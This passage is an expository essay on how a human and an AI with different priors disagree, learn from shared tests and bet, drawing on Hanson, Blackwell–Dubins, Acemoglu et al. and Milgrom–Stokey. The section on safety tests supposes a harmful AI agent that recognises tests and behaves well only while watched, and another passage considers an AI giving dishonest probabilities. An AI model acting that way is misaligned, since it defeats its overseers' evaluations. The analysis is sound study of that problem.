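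If a party instead believes that the process did not depend on whether the update is safe, it must give "safe" the same probability under both assignments. The condition then requires 0.5 to equal 0.9, so the party cannot satisfy it while the priors differ.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the disagreement to inherited temperament and still keep their prior, because the rules of inheritance are the same for both and the size of the universe doesn't influence which genes a child receives.

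### Who should move

Unlike siblings, a human and an AI have no reason to think that a lottery might have given either one the other's prior. Hanson allowed that it might be acceptable to rely on attitudes typical of one's whole species, although this would not justify differences within the species. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes this remark to mean that his argument might fail beyond a single species.

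The argument still applies among humans and among models. A person who learns that their caution comes from a chance combination of genes should discount it. Similarly, if ten training runs that differ only in their random initial weights produce starting probabilities from 0.6 to 0.95, there is no special reason to favor the 0.9 that one of them produced. These corrections bring humans closer to each other and models closer to each other, but they don't necessarily bring humans closer to models.

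The second consequence of the condition also applies between a human and an AI. A human who stays at 0.5 must believe that the AI's starting point contains no information about updates that their own lacks. That is hard to believe if the AI's training data included thousands of incident reports. The AI must also consider whether the human's starting point, which may reflect years of repairing broken servers, contains information that its own lacks.

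Who should move then depends on how reliably each process produces accurate probabilities. Suppose both parties agree that such updates are as likely to be safe as harmful, and that the human's caution doesn't depend on whether an update is safe. They also agree that this sort of training gives the AI a high starting probability of "safe" for 80% of safe updates and 30% of harmful ones. The odds of "safe", given the AI's high starting probability, are then 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73. Both should adopt this probability, so the human moves up from 0.5 and the AI down from 0.9. If the rates were 90% and 10%, the result would be 0.9 and only the human would move. If a coin toss had set the AI's starting probability, the result would be 0.5 and only the AI would move.

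These calculations work because the parties agree on how the priors arose and on the initial even odds. If the human thinks that training rewards optimistic answers and the AI does not think so, both can satisfy Hanson's condition and still disagree. His argument turns a dispute about the update into one about where the two priors came from. That can be progress, since engineers can study a training process, but it does not guarantee agreement.

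The condition also gives little help to a party that violates it. Wei Dai's *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* describes a programmer who tosses one coin to decide whether an AI will assign 0.6 or 0.4 to heads on a second, unrelated coin. The AI that receives 0.6 learns how its prior was chosen and finds that it cannot satisfy the condition. In the discussion of the post, Hanson said the obvious plan was to treat the prior as a mere label and adopt whatever number the pre-prior supports. Dai replied that the AI would build its pre-prior from its existing beliefs, so it would assign heads a probability of 0.6 however the first coin had landed, and would keep its original prior.

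Another participant objected that a sensible party can violate the condition. Suppose a lottery decides who receives a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that gives each lottery ticket its correct chance of winning, 1 in 1,000. If Sally had won, she would have superstitiously built one that gave her next ticket a chance of 1 in 10. Riana's AI violates the condition because it would have had a different prior if Sally had won, yet it seems to have no reason to move towards that prior. Hanson agreed that Riana's AI was not pre-rational as he had defined the term, but said he meant the argument for people who commonly believe that none of them is crazy. A human and an AI may not be that confident about each other's origins.

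### Giving an AI the human's prior

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed avoiding the mismatch by having the model learn from data as a human would if the human could study all of it. He was concerned more with how a neural network extends what it has learned to new cases than with agreement. The design of the network and its training favour some patterns over others and in this sense act as its prior. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano considered these biases part of the reason it may be hard to train a network to do what people want on questions where they cannot check the answers.

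The proposal separates the human's judgment from the network's ability to process data.

1. The system searches for a set of written claims about the world, called Z, that a human can understand.
2. It scores each candidate by multiplying two numbers: the probability the human would give Z before seeing the data, and the probability the human would give the data if Z were true.
3. It keeps the best candidate and trains a model to predict what the human, given Z, would say about new cases.

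Suppose the payments team has always released its work on Fridays, so the records of 2,000 past updates fit two rules equally well: "changes to the payment system are harmful" and "updates released on Fridays are harmful." A network trained in the usual way might learn either rule. If a human finds the first rule fifty times as plausible as the second, the procedure chooses the first. The choice matters when the payments team moves its releases to Tuesdays, because the two rules then make different predictions about them.

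The most immediate difficulty is that the method is useful only when the data are too extensive for a person to study, and a Z that captures the lessons of such data may itself be too long for a person to judge. The human would need help, perhaps from other AI systems, and would then have to trust those helpers. A powerful search might also find a Z that people rate highly because it is persuasive rather than true. Some of what a network learns may be impossible to put into sentences. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the further problem that systems restricted to what humans can check may lose out to unrestricted systems. It presents the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

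The proposal also gives the AI the human's prior, even if the AI's own prior is better, so any mistake in the human's prior passes to the AI. If people consult an AI because its prior is more accurate than theirs, replacing that prior loses some of the benefit.

### Other causes of the same disagreement

A human who assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 and an AI that assigns it 0.9 may still share a prior. If they do, the most common reason for the difference is that one has private information, such as when only the AI has read the code.

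They may instead differ in values, which an observer cannot separate from a difference in probabilities by looking at choices alone. Suppose the human holds the update back before the test, deploys it after a pass and holds it back after a fail. These choices fit a prior of 0.5 that the update is safe and a loss of 2 if it is harmful, but they also fit the AI's prior of 0.9 and a loss of 18. The odds of "safe" are nine times as high and the loss is nine times as large, so they cancel out. They still cancel after any further evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by the same likelihood ratio. Side bets would not reveal the difference either if everything that happens in the harmful state, including winning or losing money, mattered nine times as much.

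Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on which state is true. Savage's theory identifies a person's probabilities only by assuming that their utilities are not state-dependent. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson discussed the suggestion that one can therefore always assume a common prior and attribute every difference to utilities. He replied that one could equally well assume common utilities and attribute every difference to priors, and that people mean different things when they call an outcome unlikely and when they call it unimportant. The distinction matters a great deal to someone overseeing an AI. An AI that deploys an update after a failed test may believe the update is safe, or it may care little about the harm. The overseer can't tell which from the decision alone, and asking the AI for its probability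 helps only if it answers honestly.

A human and an AI may also consider different sets of possibilities. Suppose the AI has thought of a third state, in which the update works until a security certificate expires and then fails. It assigns 0.4 to safe, 0.4 to harmful at once and 0.2 to this delayed failure, while the human, who has not thought of delayed failure, assigns 0.5 to each of the first two. They agree that the first two are equally likely, so they could have a common prior over the states both have considered. The human is *unaware* of the third state, which differs from giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot introduce it, because the rule only removes states and rescales the rest. The AI has to explain the possibility, and the human then has to build a larger model that includes it. Liang (2018), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, studied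 a related case, in which people disagree because they learn from the same data in different ways.

People who share a prior can also disagree because they use words differently. Halpern and Kets gave the example of two people who see a car and call it burgundy. In their stylized numbers, the colour's wavelength is 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, and both people initially consider these equally likely. The first uses "burgundy" for 400 and 403, and the second uses it for 403 and 405. If the true wavelength is 403, both receive the information "burgundy". Asked the precise question of whether the wavelength is below 404, the first is certain that it is, and the second gives it a probability of 1/2.

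People who receive the same message may not get the same information from it, which undermines the slogan that people with the same information must agree. Halpern and Kets proved that when words have a single meaning, people with a common prior who receive the same message have the same posteriors, provided that each believes everyone received it. When meanings can differ, everyone must also believe that everyone holds this belief, and so on without end.

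They also showed that ambiguity cannot account for every difference in priors. In their example, one person knows whether a claim is true, while two others assign it probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. These two are certain that the claim is true exactly when the first person believes it. All three interpret a statement about the first person's belief in the same way, so differing interpretations of the claim cannot explain why the two assign different probabilities.

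The same idea suggests a way for the human and the AI to test whether their disagreement is about the meaning of a word. If the human counts a slow website as harm and the AI counts only a crash, they mean different things by "safe." They can replace the word with a claim they both read the same way, such as "the server will log fewer than 100 errors on the first day," and see whether they still disagree.

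### What questions about beliefs can reveal

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of questions about what each party believes, what it thinks the other believes, and so on is enough to find the cause of a disagreement. His theorem concerns models with finitely many states, in which the players' priors may differ but have a *common support*, meaning that they give positive probability to the same states. For any such model and any number N, there is another model with a common prior in which, at some state, each player's beliefs up to level N are exactly the same as in the original model. Level 1 consists of beliefs about the facts, level 2 of beliefs about other players' level-1 beliefs, and so on.

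Lipman showed how to build the second model for two players who assign 2/3 and 1/3 to the same state. Here the AI assigns probability 2/3 to "safe", the human assigns it 1/3, and neither has private information. To match two levels of belief, the model uses four copies of the safe state, S1 to S4, and four of the harmful state, H1 to H4. All eight are equally likely under the common prior. The players' information is as follows.

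| | Cell | Probability of safe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | S1, S2, H1 | 2/3 |
| AI | S3, S4, H2 | 2/3 |
| AI | H3, H4 | 0 |
| Human | S1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| Human | S2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
| Human | S3, S4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is S1. The AI considers S1, S2 and H1 possible and assigns 2/3 to "safe". The human would assign 1/3 in all three states, so the AI is certain that the human assigns 1/3. The human is likewise certain that the AI assigns 2/3. Their probabilities for "safe" and their beliefs about each other's probabilities are the same as if they had different priors and no private information.

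The difference appears at the third level. The AI considers S2 possible, and in S2 the human would consider H3 and H4 possible, where the AI would assign 0. The AI therefore cannot be certain that the human knows the AI's number. Each further level of agreement between the two models requires twice as many copies, so matching ten levels takes 1,024 copies of each state, and no finite number of copies can match every level.

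In this small model, conversation would eventually expose the difference. If the AI announces 2/3 and the human replies 1/3, the AI rules out S2 and moves to 1/2. When it announces 1/2, the human moves there too. With more copies, the two would repeat their original numbers for longer before agreeing, as in the long dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis.

The exception is a disagreement about what is possible. If the AI is certain that the update is safe and also certain that the human is certain it is harmful, no common prior could have produced its beliefs. Milder disagreements, such as 0.2 against 0.692, can always be explained by private information. Lipman warned that this does not make different priors unimportant, since two models that match to a very high level can still lead to quite different behaviour.

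Finding the cause therefore requires evidence beyond the parties' stated beliefs, such as a record of what each has seen. An engineer can get some of this evidence by putting the same question to a fresh copy of the AI that has not read the update's code. If the copy gives 0.5, the code accounts for the original model's 0.9. If the copy also gives 0.9, the number comes from training, where it may reflect thousands of relevant incident reports or only a general bias toward optimistic answers. To tell which, the engineer would have to check the training data or how the model's past predictions turned out.

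## Whether shared evidence ends the disagreement

A human and an AI with different priors might hope to settle their disagreement by gathering evidence that both can see. *Change My View?* (2026) uses Nielsen and Stewart's name, the optimistic thesis about learning, for the view that rational people who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. Several theorems support this view, but they assume that people who disagree about a hypothesis still agree about what the evidence means.

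### Repeated tests

Suppose the human and the AI run the test from the deployment example many times. Each run gives the right answer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Every pass multiplies both parties' odds of "safe" by 4 and every fail divides them by 4, so only the number of passes minus the number of fails matters.

| Passes minus fails | Human: probability of safe | AI: probability of safe | Gap |
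|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| −2 | 0.059 | 0.360 | 0.301 |
| −1 | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.492 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| +1 | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.173 |
| +2 | 0.941 | 0.993 | 0.052 |
| +4 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | 0.003 |

The AI's odds stay nine times the human's, but their probabilities converge because a factor of nine barely changes a probability once the odds are thousands to one in either direction. Each pass multiplies the odds by 4, so the ninefold gap equals the effect of about 1.6 passes (4^1.6 ≈ 9).

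Ten tests are usually enough to end the disagreement. A safe update passes eight of them on average, raising the human's odds that it is safe to 4,096 to 1. A harmful update fails eight on average, lowering the AI's probability of "safe" to about 0.002. Agreement comes this quickly only if the runs are independent. If the test is a fixed script that gives the same answer every time, repeating it adds no evidence.

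### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P does. Then, according to Q, it is certain that

the largest value of |P(E given the first n observations) − Q(E given the first n observations)|

shrinks to zero as n grows, where E can be any event, including one about the entire future. If P also gives probability zero to every event to which Q does, both people are certain that their forecasts will merge. The version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) is close to the deployment example. Two people have different priors about some unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, but they agree about which values are possible and about how each value would generate the data.

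For shared evidence to end a disagreement, it is nearly essential that the two sides agree about what is possible. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) proved in *Merging and testing opinions* that if P gives every finite record a positive probability and merges with Q, then P cannot have ruled out anything that Q allows. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the example of two people who will never revise their views, whatever the coin does, because one is certain that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it does so 75% of the time.

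Merging can also be slow. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a skeptic initially expects heads with probability 0.11 and an optimist with probability 0.89, though neither rules out any possible bias of the coin. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event about the whole future still differ by 0.23. Agreement about the next few outcomes can therefore come much sooner than the strong form of agreement in the theorem.

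### When the test itself is in doubt

The theorem concerns forecasts of future observations, but the human and the AI care about whether the update is safe. They can agree about every future test result and still disagree about safety. The following case adapts one mentioned in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006).

Suppose both parties give a probability of 0.75 to the test working as described, and 0.25 to its being reversed, so that it passes harmful updates 80% of the time and safe ones 20% of the time. The test could be reversed if it counts error messages and only the harmful updates switch off error logging. The parties run thousands of tests, and the pass rate settles at 20%. Either the update is harmful and the test works, or the update is safe and the test is reversed. Both explanations predict a 20% pass rate, so more tests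 cannot distinguish between them.

The results are three times as likely on the first explanation, so they divide the odds of "safe" by 3. The human's probability of "safe" ends at 0.25 and the AI's at 0.75, which is above the deployment threshold of 2/3. After thousands of failed tests, the AI would still deploy the update and the human would hold it back, even though they agree about the next test, as Blackwell and Dubins proved.

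The general formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule for a single observation:

final odds of safe = prior odds × f(r if safe) / f(r if harmful).

r is the long-run pass rate, and f is how likely the person thought that rate was in each case before any tests. However many results come in, they amount to one observation of r. If the person thinks every pass rate is at least slightly possible in both cases, the ratio is never zero or infinite, so the prior always affects the person's conclusion.

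Models in which people are certain how the test works avoid this problem but have an odd consequence. A working test passes a safe update 80% of the time, so even a safe update has only about a one in five billion chance of passing a hundred times in a row. Someone certain about the test would attribute such a run to luck and become surer than ever that the update was safe, though most people would suspect the test. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would help a candidate for promotion and five would help more, but 2,000 would make the president start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

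### How small doubts can have large effects

A 25% chance that the test is reversed is a serious doubt. If the chance were one in a thousand, a 20% pass rate would leave the human's probability at 0.001 and the AI's at 0.009, so they would agree for any practical purpose. This example doesn't show that small doubts are always harmless.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that small doubts about how evidence arises can leave two people expecting to disagree even after they see the same evidence. For any model in which people are certain how the evidence arises, one can add doubts, as small as one likes, that make each person nearly certain of learning the truth and also nearly certain that their beliefs will end up far apart.

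In their construction for the deployment example, each party gives 99% probability to the test working roughly as that party expects and 1% to the test being uninformative. If the test is uninformative, every pass rate is equally likely for safe and harmful updates alike. The human expects safe updates to pass 80% of the time and harmful ones 20%, give or take half a percentage point. The AI expects 82% and 18%, with the same margin.

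1. Suppose the pass rate settles at 20%. The human becomes nearly certain that the update is harmful.
2. The AI had thought that a working test would produce a rate near 82% or 18%. It concludes that the test is uninformative and stays at 0.9.
3. If the rate had settled at 18%, the AI would have become nearly certain of harm, and the human would have stayed at 0.5.
4. Each party can work this out in advance. Each therefore expects to learn the truth while the other learns nothing.

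Before any tests, their probabilities differ by 0.4. Both expect endless testing to leave them about 0.5 apart on average. Shrinking the 1% doubt does not prevent this, and neither does bringing the expected rates closer together, as long as the margins also shrink enough that they never overlap.

The AI dismisses the test over two percentage points, even though 20% is much closer to 18% than to 82%, because it treats every rate outside its narrow margins as equally surprising. With a smoother probability curve, a near miss would count in favour of the closer explanation. How strongly it counted would depend on the curve's *tails*, meaning how fast the probability falls off far from the expected rate.

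Let f be the curve that describes a party's uncertainty around the rate it expects, and let m measure how tightly the curve is concentrated. If the parties expect safe updates to pass at rates a and b, and harmful ones at 1 − a and 1 − b, they can count on agreeing in the limit of small doubts when

f(m × (a + b − 1)) / f(m × |a − b|) → 0 as m grows.

The denominator measures how well one party's expected rate fits the other's idea of the correct explanation, and the numerator measures how well it fits the other's idea of the wrong one. The condition requires the fit with the wrong explanation to become negligible relative to the fit with the correct one.

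Suppose the human expects safe updates to pass 80% of the time and harmful ones 20%, while the AI expects 60% and 40%. The pass rate settles at 20%, which is 20 percentage points below the rate the AI expects for harmful updates and 40 points below the rate it expects for safe ones.

- With a normal curve and a standard deviation of 5 points, these are misses of 4 and 8 standard deviations. The result is about 26 billion times as likely if the update is harmful, so the AI is convinced.
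- With a curve whose tails fall off as the square of the distance, the result is only 4 times as likely if the update is harmful. The AI's odds drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. This is exactly where one failed test left it in the original example. Making the AI ten times as confident beforehand changes nothing, because both misses become ten times as large relative to the curve's width and their ratio stays the same.

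Normal and exponential distributions have thin tails and lead to agreement. The Pareto distribution and Student's t-distribution have fat tails, which fall off as a power of the distance, and they allow lasting disagreement whenever the expected rates differ. A normal distribution becomes a t-distribution when its variance is uncertain, so fat tails are natural for someone who doubts their own model. Such doubt is usually sensible, but here it can sustain disagreement.

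But for smooth curves, the disagreement is small if the parties expect nearly the same rates. If the AI in the fat-tailed case had expected 78% and 22%, the 20% pass rate would have been 841 times as likely for a harmful update, and the AI would have ended at about 0.01. The theorem shows that some small doubts prevent agreement, but it doesn't show how often real doubts have the required form.

People whose beliefs eventually diverge may agree for a long time first. In one case computed by Acemoglu and colleagues, two people start at 2/3 and 1/3 with doubts of about one in a thousand. The expected gap between them shrinks at first, starts growing rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 5/9. A few results show only whether the pass rate is high or low, which both people interpret in the same way. Thousands of results reveal the exact pass rate, over which their models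 differ. A human and an AI who stop after a couple of dozen tests may therefore agree more closely than a pair who continue.

Public opinion did not converge during the murder trial of O.J. Simpson. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, report surveys that Brigham and Wasserman conducted over a year. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of Black respondents thought that Simpson was guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments, 70% and 12% did, widening the gap from 44 points to 58. After the verdict, the gap was still 48 points. Different views about how far to trust the evidence would explain this pattern, but the surveys cannot establish this, because respondents may have followed different parts of the trial.

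### What each side expects from the next test

Most real decisions are about whether to run one more test, and each side usually has some idea of how the result will change the other's beliefs. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, studied this for two people who have different priors, know each other's priors, and agree about how the test works. They proved that, under certain conditions, each person expects a more informative test to bring the other's average estimate closer to that person's own prior.

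In the deployment example, a pass takes the human to 0.8 and a fail takes the human to 0.2. The AI thinks that a pass has a probability of 0.74, so it expects the human's posterior to average

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644,

up from 0.5. The human thinks that a pass has a probability of 0.5, and therefore expects the AI's posterior to average

0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.692 = 0.833,

down from 0.9. Neither expects its own probability to move on average. A Bayesian who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today.

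This happens because evidence tends to favour the truth, and the parties disagree about what the truth is likely to be. The human's posterior will average 0.68 if the update is safe and 0.32 if it is harmful. The human thinks the two cases are equally likely and so expects an average of 0.5, while the AI thinks the update is 90% likely to be safe and so expects 0.644.

A more accurate test strengthens the effect.

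| Probability that the test is right | Human's average posterior, as the AI expects | AI's average posterior, as the human expects | Average gap the AI expects | Average gap the human expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| 0.95 | 0.824 | 0.658 | 0.076 | 0.158 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Both parties favour testing, for opposite reasons. The AI expects the test to reassure the human, and the human expects it to make the AI less optimistic. If the human makes the decision, they release the update if it passes a test and withhold it otherwise. Testing therefore raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.68 by the AI's estimate and from 0 to 0.2 by the human's. In other settings, expecting evidence to change the other party's mind can make a bargainer wait for news instead of settling, or lead an adviser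 to choose evidence for its effect on the listener.

These are averages, and a particular result can still push the parties apart, as a failed test does here.

With only two states, the theorem's conditions always hold. With more, Kartik and colleagues require that the states have an order, such as from least to most damage. The ratio of one person's prior to the other's must never switch between rising and falling as one moves up this order, and higher test results must consistently point towards higher states.

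The conclusion can fail without this condition. Suppose an update may do no damage (0), minor damage (1) or major damage (2). The AI's probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it expects damage of 1.0. The human's probabilities are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, so the human expects 1.2. A test reveals only whether there will be any damage. If it shows that there will be, the human's estimate rises to about 1.85, because the human considers major damage much more likely than minor damage. The AI gives this outcome a probability of 0.9, so it expects the test to raise the human's estimate to 1.66 on average, further from its own estimate. An AI in this position would have a reason to oppose the test, or to ask for one that also measures how bad the damage would be.

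Whether shared evidence reduces disagreement can also depend on how one measures it. QuantEcon describes five states, numbered 1 to 5, to which one person gives equal probabilities and the other gives 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Both then learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Before learning this, both expect the gap between their average estimates of the state's number to shrink from 0.8 to 0.35 or less. But they also expect the largest gap between their probabilities for any event to grow from 0.2, to 0.3 according to the first person and 0.23 according to the second.

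### Whether a passed safety test shows safety

All of this assumes that the human and the AI agree about how the test works. They may well disagree, particularly when they are testing an AI. The following numbers are again invented for illustration.

Suppose they must decide whether to deploy an AI agent, with the same priors and payoffs as before. Each test gives the agent an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's files, and records whether it does. A safe agent passes every test. A harmful agent that cannot tell tests from real work fails half of them, while one that can tell behaves well during tests and passes them all.

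Let q be the probability that a harmful agent can tell when it is being tested. A long run of passes rules out the harmful agents that cannot tell, which multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 1/q. The human thinks that q is 0.6, so the human's odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.67 to 1, a probability of 0.625. The human's probability reaches that value, to three decimal places, after only ten passes, and thousands more would not raise it to the threshold of 2/3. The AI thinks that q is 0.01, so its odds rise from 9 to 1 to 900 to 1.

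Both parties have updated correctly, though an observer might think that the human is stubbornly ignoring a perfect record. Changing the human's prior to match the AI's would hide their disagreement about q without resolving it. The same thing can happen with other evidence about AI systems. A high benchmark score, for example, may mean that a model is capable or that its training data included the questions.

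The parties can settle the value of q with other kinds of evidence, but not with more passes. They could build agents that they know to be harmful, give some of them the means to recognize tests, and count how many the tests catch. If the human then lowered q from 0.6 to 0.1, a long run of passes would raise the human's probability to 0.91, and both parties would deploy. The human might object that agents built to be harmful differ from ones that become harmful by accident in training. That would be another disagreement about what evidence means, and the parties would need more evidence to settle it.

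## Betting on the disagreement

People who disagree about an event can bet on it. Economists call a trade *speculative* when the parties make it only because their beliefs differ, not to share a risk or meet different needs. Whether rational people will make such trades depends largely on why they disagree.

### A ticket on the update

In the deployment example, before the test, the human gives "safe" a probability of 0.5 and the AI gives it 0.9. Suppose the AI has its own budget. The human writes a ticket that pays its holder 1 if the update is safe and nothing if it is harmful, and sells it to the AI for 0.7.

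| | If safe | If harmful | Expected gain, by own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (seller) | −0.3 | +0.7 | 0.2 |
| AI (buyer) | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each expects to gain 0.2, although whatever one wins, the other loses. Their priors are common knowledge, so neither is surprised that the other wants to bet. Both would accept any price between 0.5 and 0.9.

A middleman who knows nothing about software could also profit. The middleman buys a ticket from the human at 0.55, sells it to the AI at 0.85, and keeps 0.30 whether or not the update is safe. The human and the AI each expect to gain 0.05, but together they are certain to lose 0.30.

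Now suppose both parties started at 0.5 and the AI reached 0.9 by reading the code. Its offer to pay 0.7 is then evidence that it found something reassuring, so a human who understands this will not sell at that price.

### Why private information alone creates no trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem. Their traders start from an efficient allocation, so before any news arrives they have already bought whatever insurance they wanted, and no further trade could help one of them without hurting another. If someone proposes an exchange after receiving private news, the only possible motive is to profit from that news, so the other side can treat the offer itself as a warning.

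One of their examples shows how much reasoning this takes. In the version here, Alice and Bob share a prior over an update's safety and a gauge reading from 1 to 5.

| Reading | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice can tell only whether the reading is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Under the proposed bet, Bob pays Alice 1 if the update is safe, and she pays him 1 if it is harmful. The true reading is 3. Alice knows only that it is in {3, 4} and gives "safe" a probability of 2/3. Bob knows only that it is in {2, 3} and gives "harmful" a probability of 2/3. If they reason no further, they both accept the bet.

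Suppose Alice thinks one step further and asks whether Bob would accept. He would accept at either 3 or 4, so she concludes that she would learn nothing from his acceptance, and she still bets.

1. Bob refuses at reading 1, where the update is probably safe. Alice refuses at reading 5, where it is probably harmful.
2. If Alice sees {1, 2} and Bob accepts, the reading must be 2, which is bad for her, so she refuses there too. Bob refuses at {4, 5} for the same reason.
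3. When Alice sees {3, 4}, Bob's acceptance therefore means that the reading is 3, where safe and harmful are equally likely. Bob draws the same conclusion about her.

The bet is now worth exactly nothing to either of them, and if they dislike risk even slightly, they decline it.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is common knowledge that everyone would gain from some trade. Before the news arrived, the traders could have agreed to make that trade if this became common knowledge and otherwise to do nothing, and each would have expected to gain from the agreement. But the starting allocation left no such gains, so the trade cannot exist. According to Milgrom and Stokey, the economist Milton Harris named this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

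The theorem holds without a common prior as long as the traders' beliefs are *concordant*, meaning that they agree on how likely each piece of news is given the facts. The human and the AI satisfy this condition because both think the test is right with probability 0.8. Suppose a rule limits them to one ticket, which the human has already sold to the AI. After a failed test, the ticket is worth 0.2 to the human and 0.692 to the AI, so the AI keeps it. The AI also values the ticket more than the human does after a pass, so they don't trade again whatever the result.

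The market price would move even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey showed that relative prices can change in proportion to the likelihood of the news, whatever the traders' priors. A ticket priced at 0.7 would go to about 0.90 after a pass and 0.37 after a fail, the same as the beliefs of a third Bayesian whose prior was 0.7.

### Without a common prior, some bet always exists

The ticket is an example of a general result. When there are finitely many states, players have a common prior exactly when no bet exists for which it is common knowledge, in every state, that every player expects to gain.

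*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short geometric proof. With only two states, a prior is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The human's prior is 0.5 and the AI's is 0.9, so any number between them, such as the ticket's price of 0.7, separates the two.

With three states, each possible prior is a point in a triangle. The priors that could have produced a player's posteriors fill a region whose corners are those posteriors. If two players' regions share a point, that point is a common prior. Otherwise, a straight line separates the regions. The line corresponds to a list of payments, one for each state, whose expected value is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. If one player accepts the payments and the other takes the opposite side, both expect to gain, no matter what they have learned. The same idea works with more states and players,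 but requires more dimensions.

In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) traces the result to his 1991 doctoral thesis and notes that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly proved it a year earlier. He attached little importance to it at the time and put it in the appendix of a later article. Yossi Feinberg then found it independently. Morris also restates the result using a middleman who has a prior but no private information. If that prior could have produced every player's posteriors, the middleman cannot expect to profit from any bets the players would accept. Otherwise, the middleman can always find bets that they would accept and he would expect to profit from. No single prior fits both the human and the AI, so any middleman can expect to profit by betting with them, and the one who buys at 0.55 and sells at 0.85 is certain to profit.

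### Buying in order to resell

*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) describes a share that keeps changing hands because investors read the same public news differently. Each period, the share pays a dividend of either 1 or nothing. Two groups of investors agree that only the latest dividend helps predict the next one, but disagree about how. Both groups value money received one period later at 0.75 times the same amount received now.

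| Latest dividend | Chance of a dividend next: group 1 | Chance of a dividend next: group 2 | Value if held forever: group 1 | Value if held forever: group 2 | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| Paid | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

Group 2 values the share more in both rows, so one might expect it to own the share throughout, at prices of 1.45 and 1.91. But a member of group 1 could then buy when there has been no dividend, wait for the first one, and sell to group 2 for 1.91. By group 1's probabilities, this plan is worth

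(3/8 + (3/8)² + (3/8)³ + …) × (1 + 1.91) = 1.75.

Competition within group 1 therefore raises the price after no dividend to at least 1.75. That makes the share worth 2.03 to a member of group 2 who buys it after a dividend and plans to sell it to group 1 when the dividends stop. Each increase in one price raises the other, until they settle at 24/13 and 27/13, the figures in the last column.

So after a period without a dividend, the price is 0.39 more than anyone would pay to hold the share forever. Nobody has private information or miscalculates. Buyers pay the extra because they expect to sell the share to people they consider too optimistic.

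The example depends on a ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). In the ticket case the human could act on a pessimistic belief by writing a ticket, but here pessimists can only stay out of the market, so the most optimistic group sets the price. Harrison and Kreps also assumed that each group could afford all the shares and was certain of its own probabilities, so no record of dividends would change its mind. They expected the same behaviour to persist, though less visibly, if short selling were allowed.

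### When different priors produce no bet

People with different priors do not always trade when news arrives. In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) worked out which differences in priors lead to trade under several definitions of an efficient starting point. If people could already trade on an event before the news, their different priors about it give them no further reason to trade. He also found that fewer differences lead to trade when people have private signals and need an incentive to reveal them honestly.

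*No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors* (Gizatulina and Hellman, 2019) went further and argued that the classical theorem holds even when traders have different priors, as long as their rationality is common knowledge. The ticket does not contradict this result, because the classical theorem starts from an efficient allocation and the human and the AI had not yet reached one. Hellman and Pintér point out that many people treat "no trade" and "no betting" as synonyms, though they are different claims.

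Gizatulina and Hellman found that trade becomes acceptable again if at least one side thinks the other might be slightly irrational. In the gauge example, suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob bets without considering why she accepts. Such a Bob would also accept at reading 4, which is good for her. So when she sees {3, 4} and he accepts, her probability of "safe" is about 0.54 rather than 0.5. She expects to gain, and could pay a rational Bob a small sum to take the other side.

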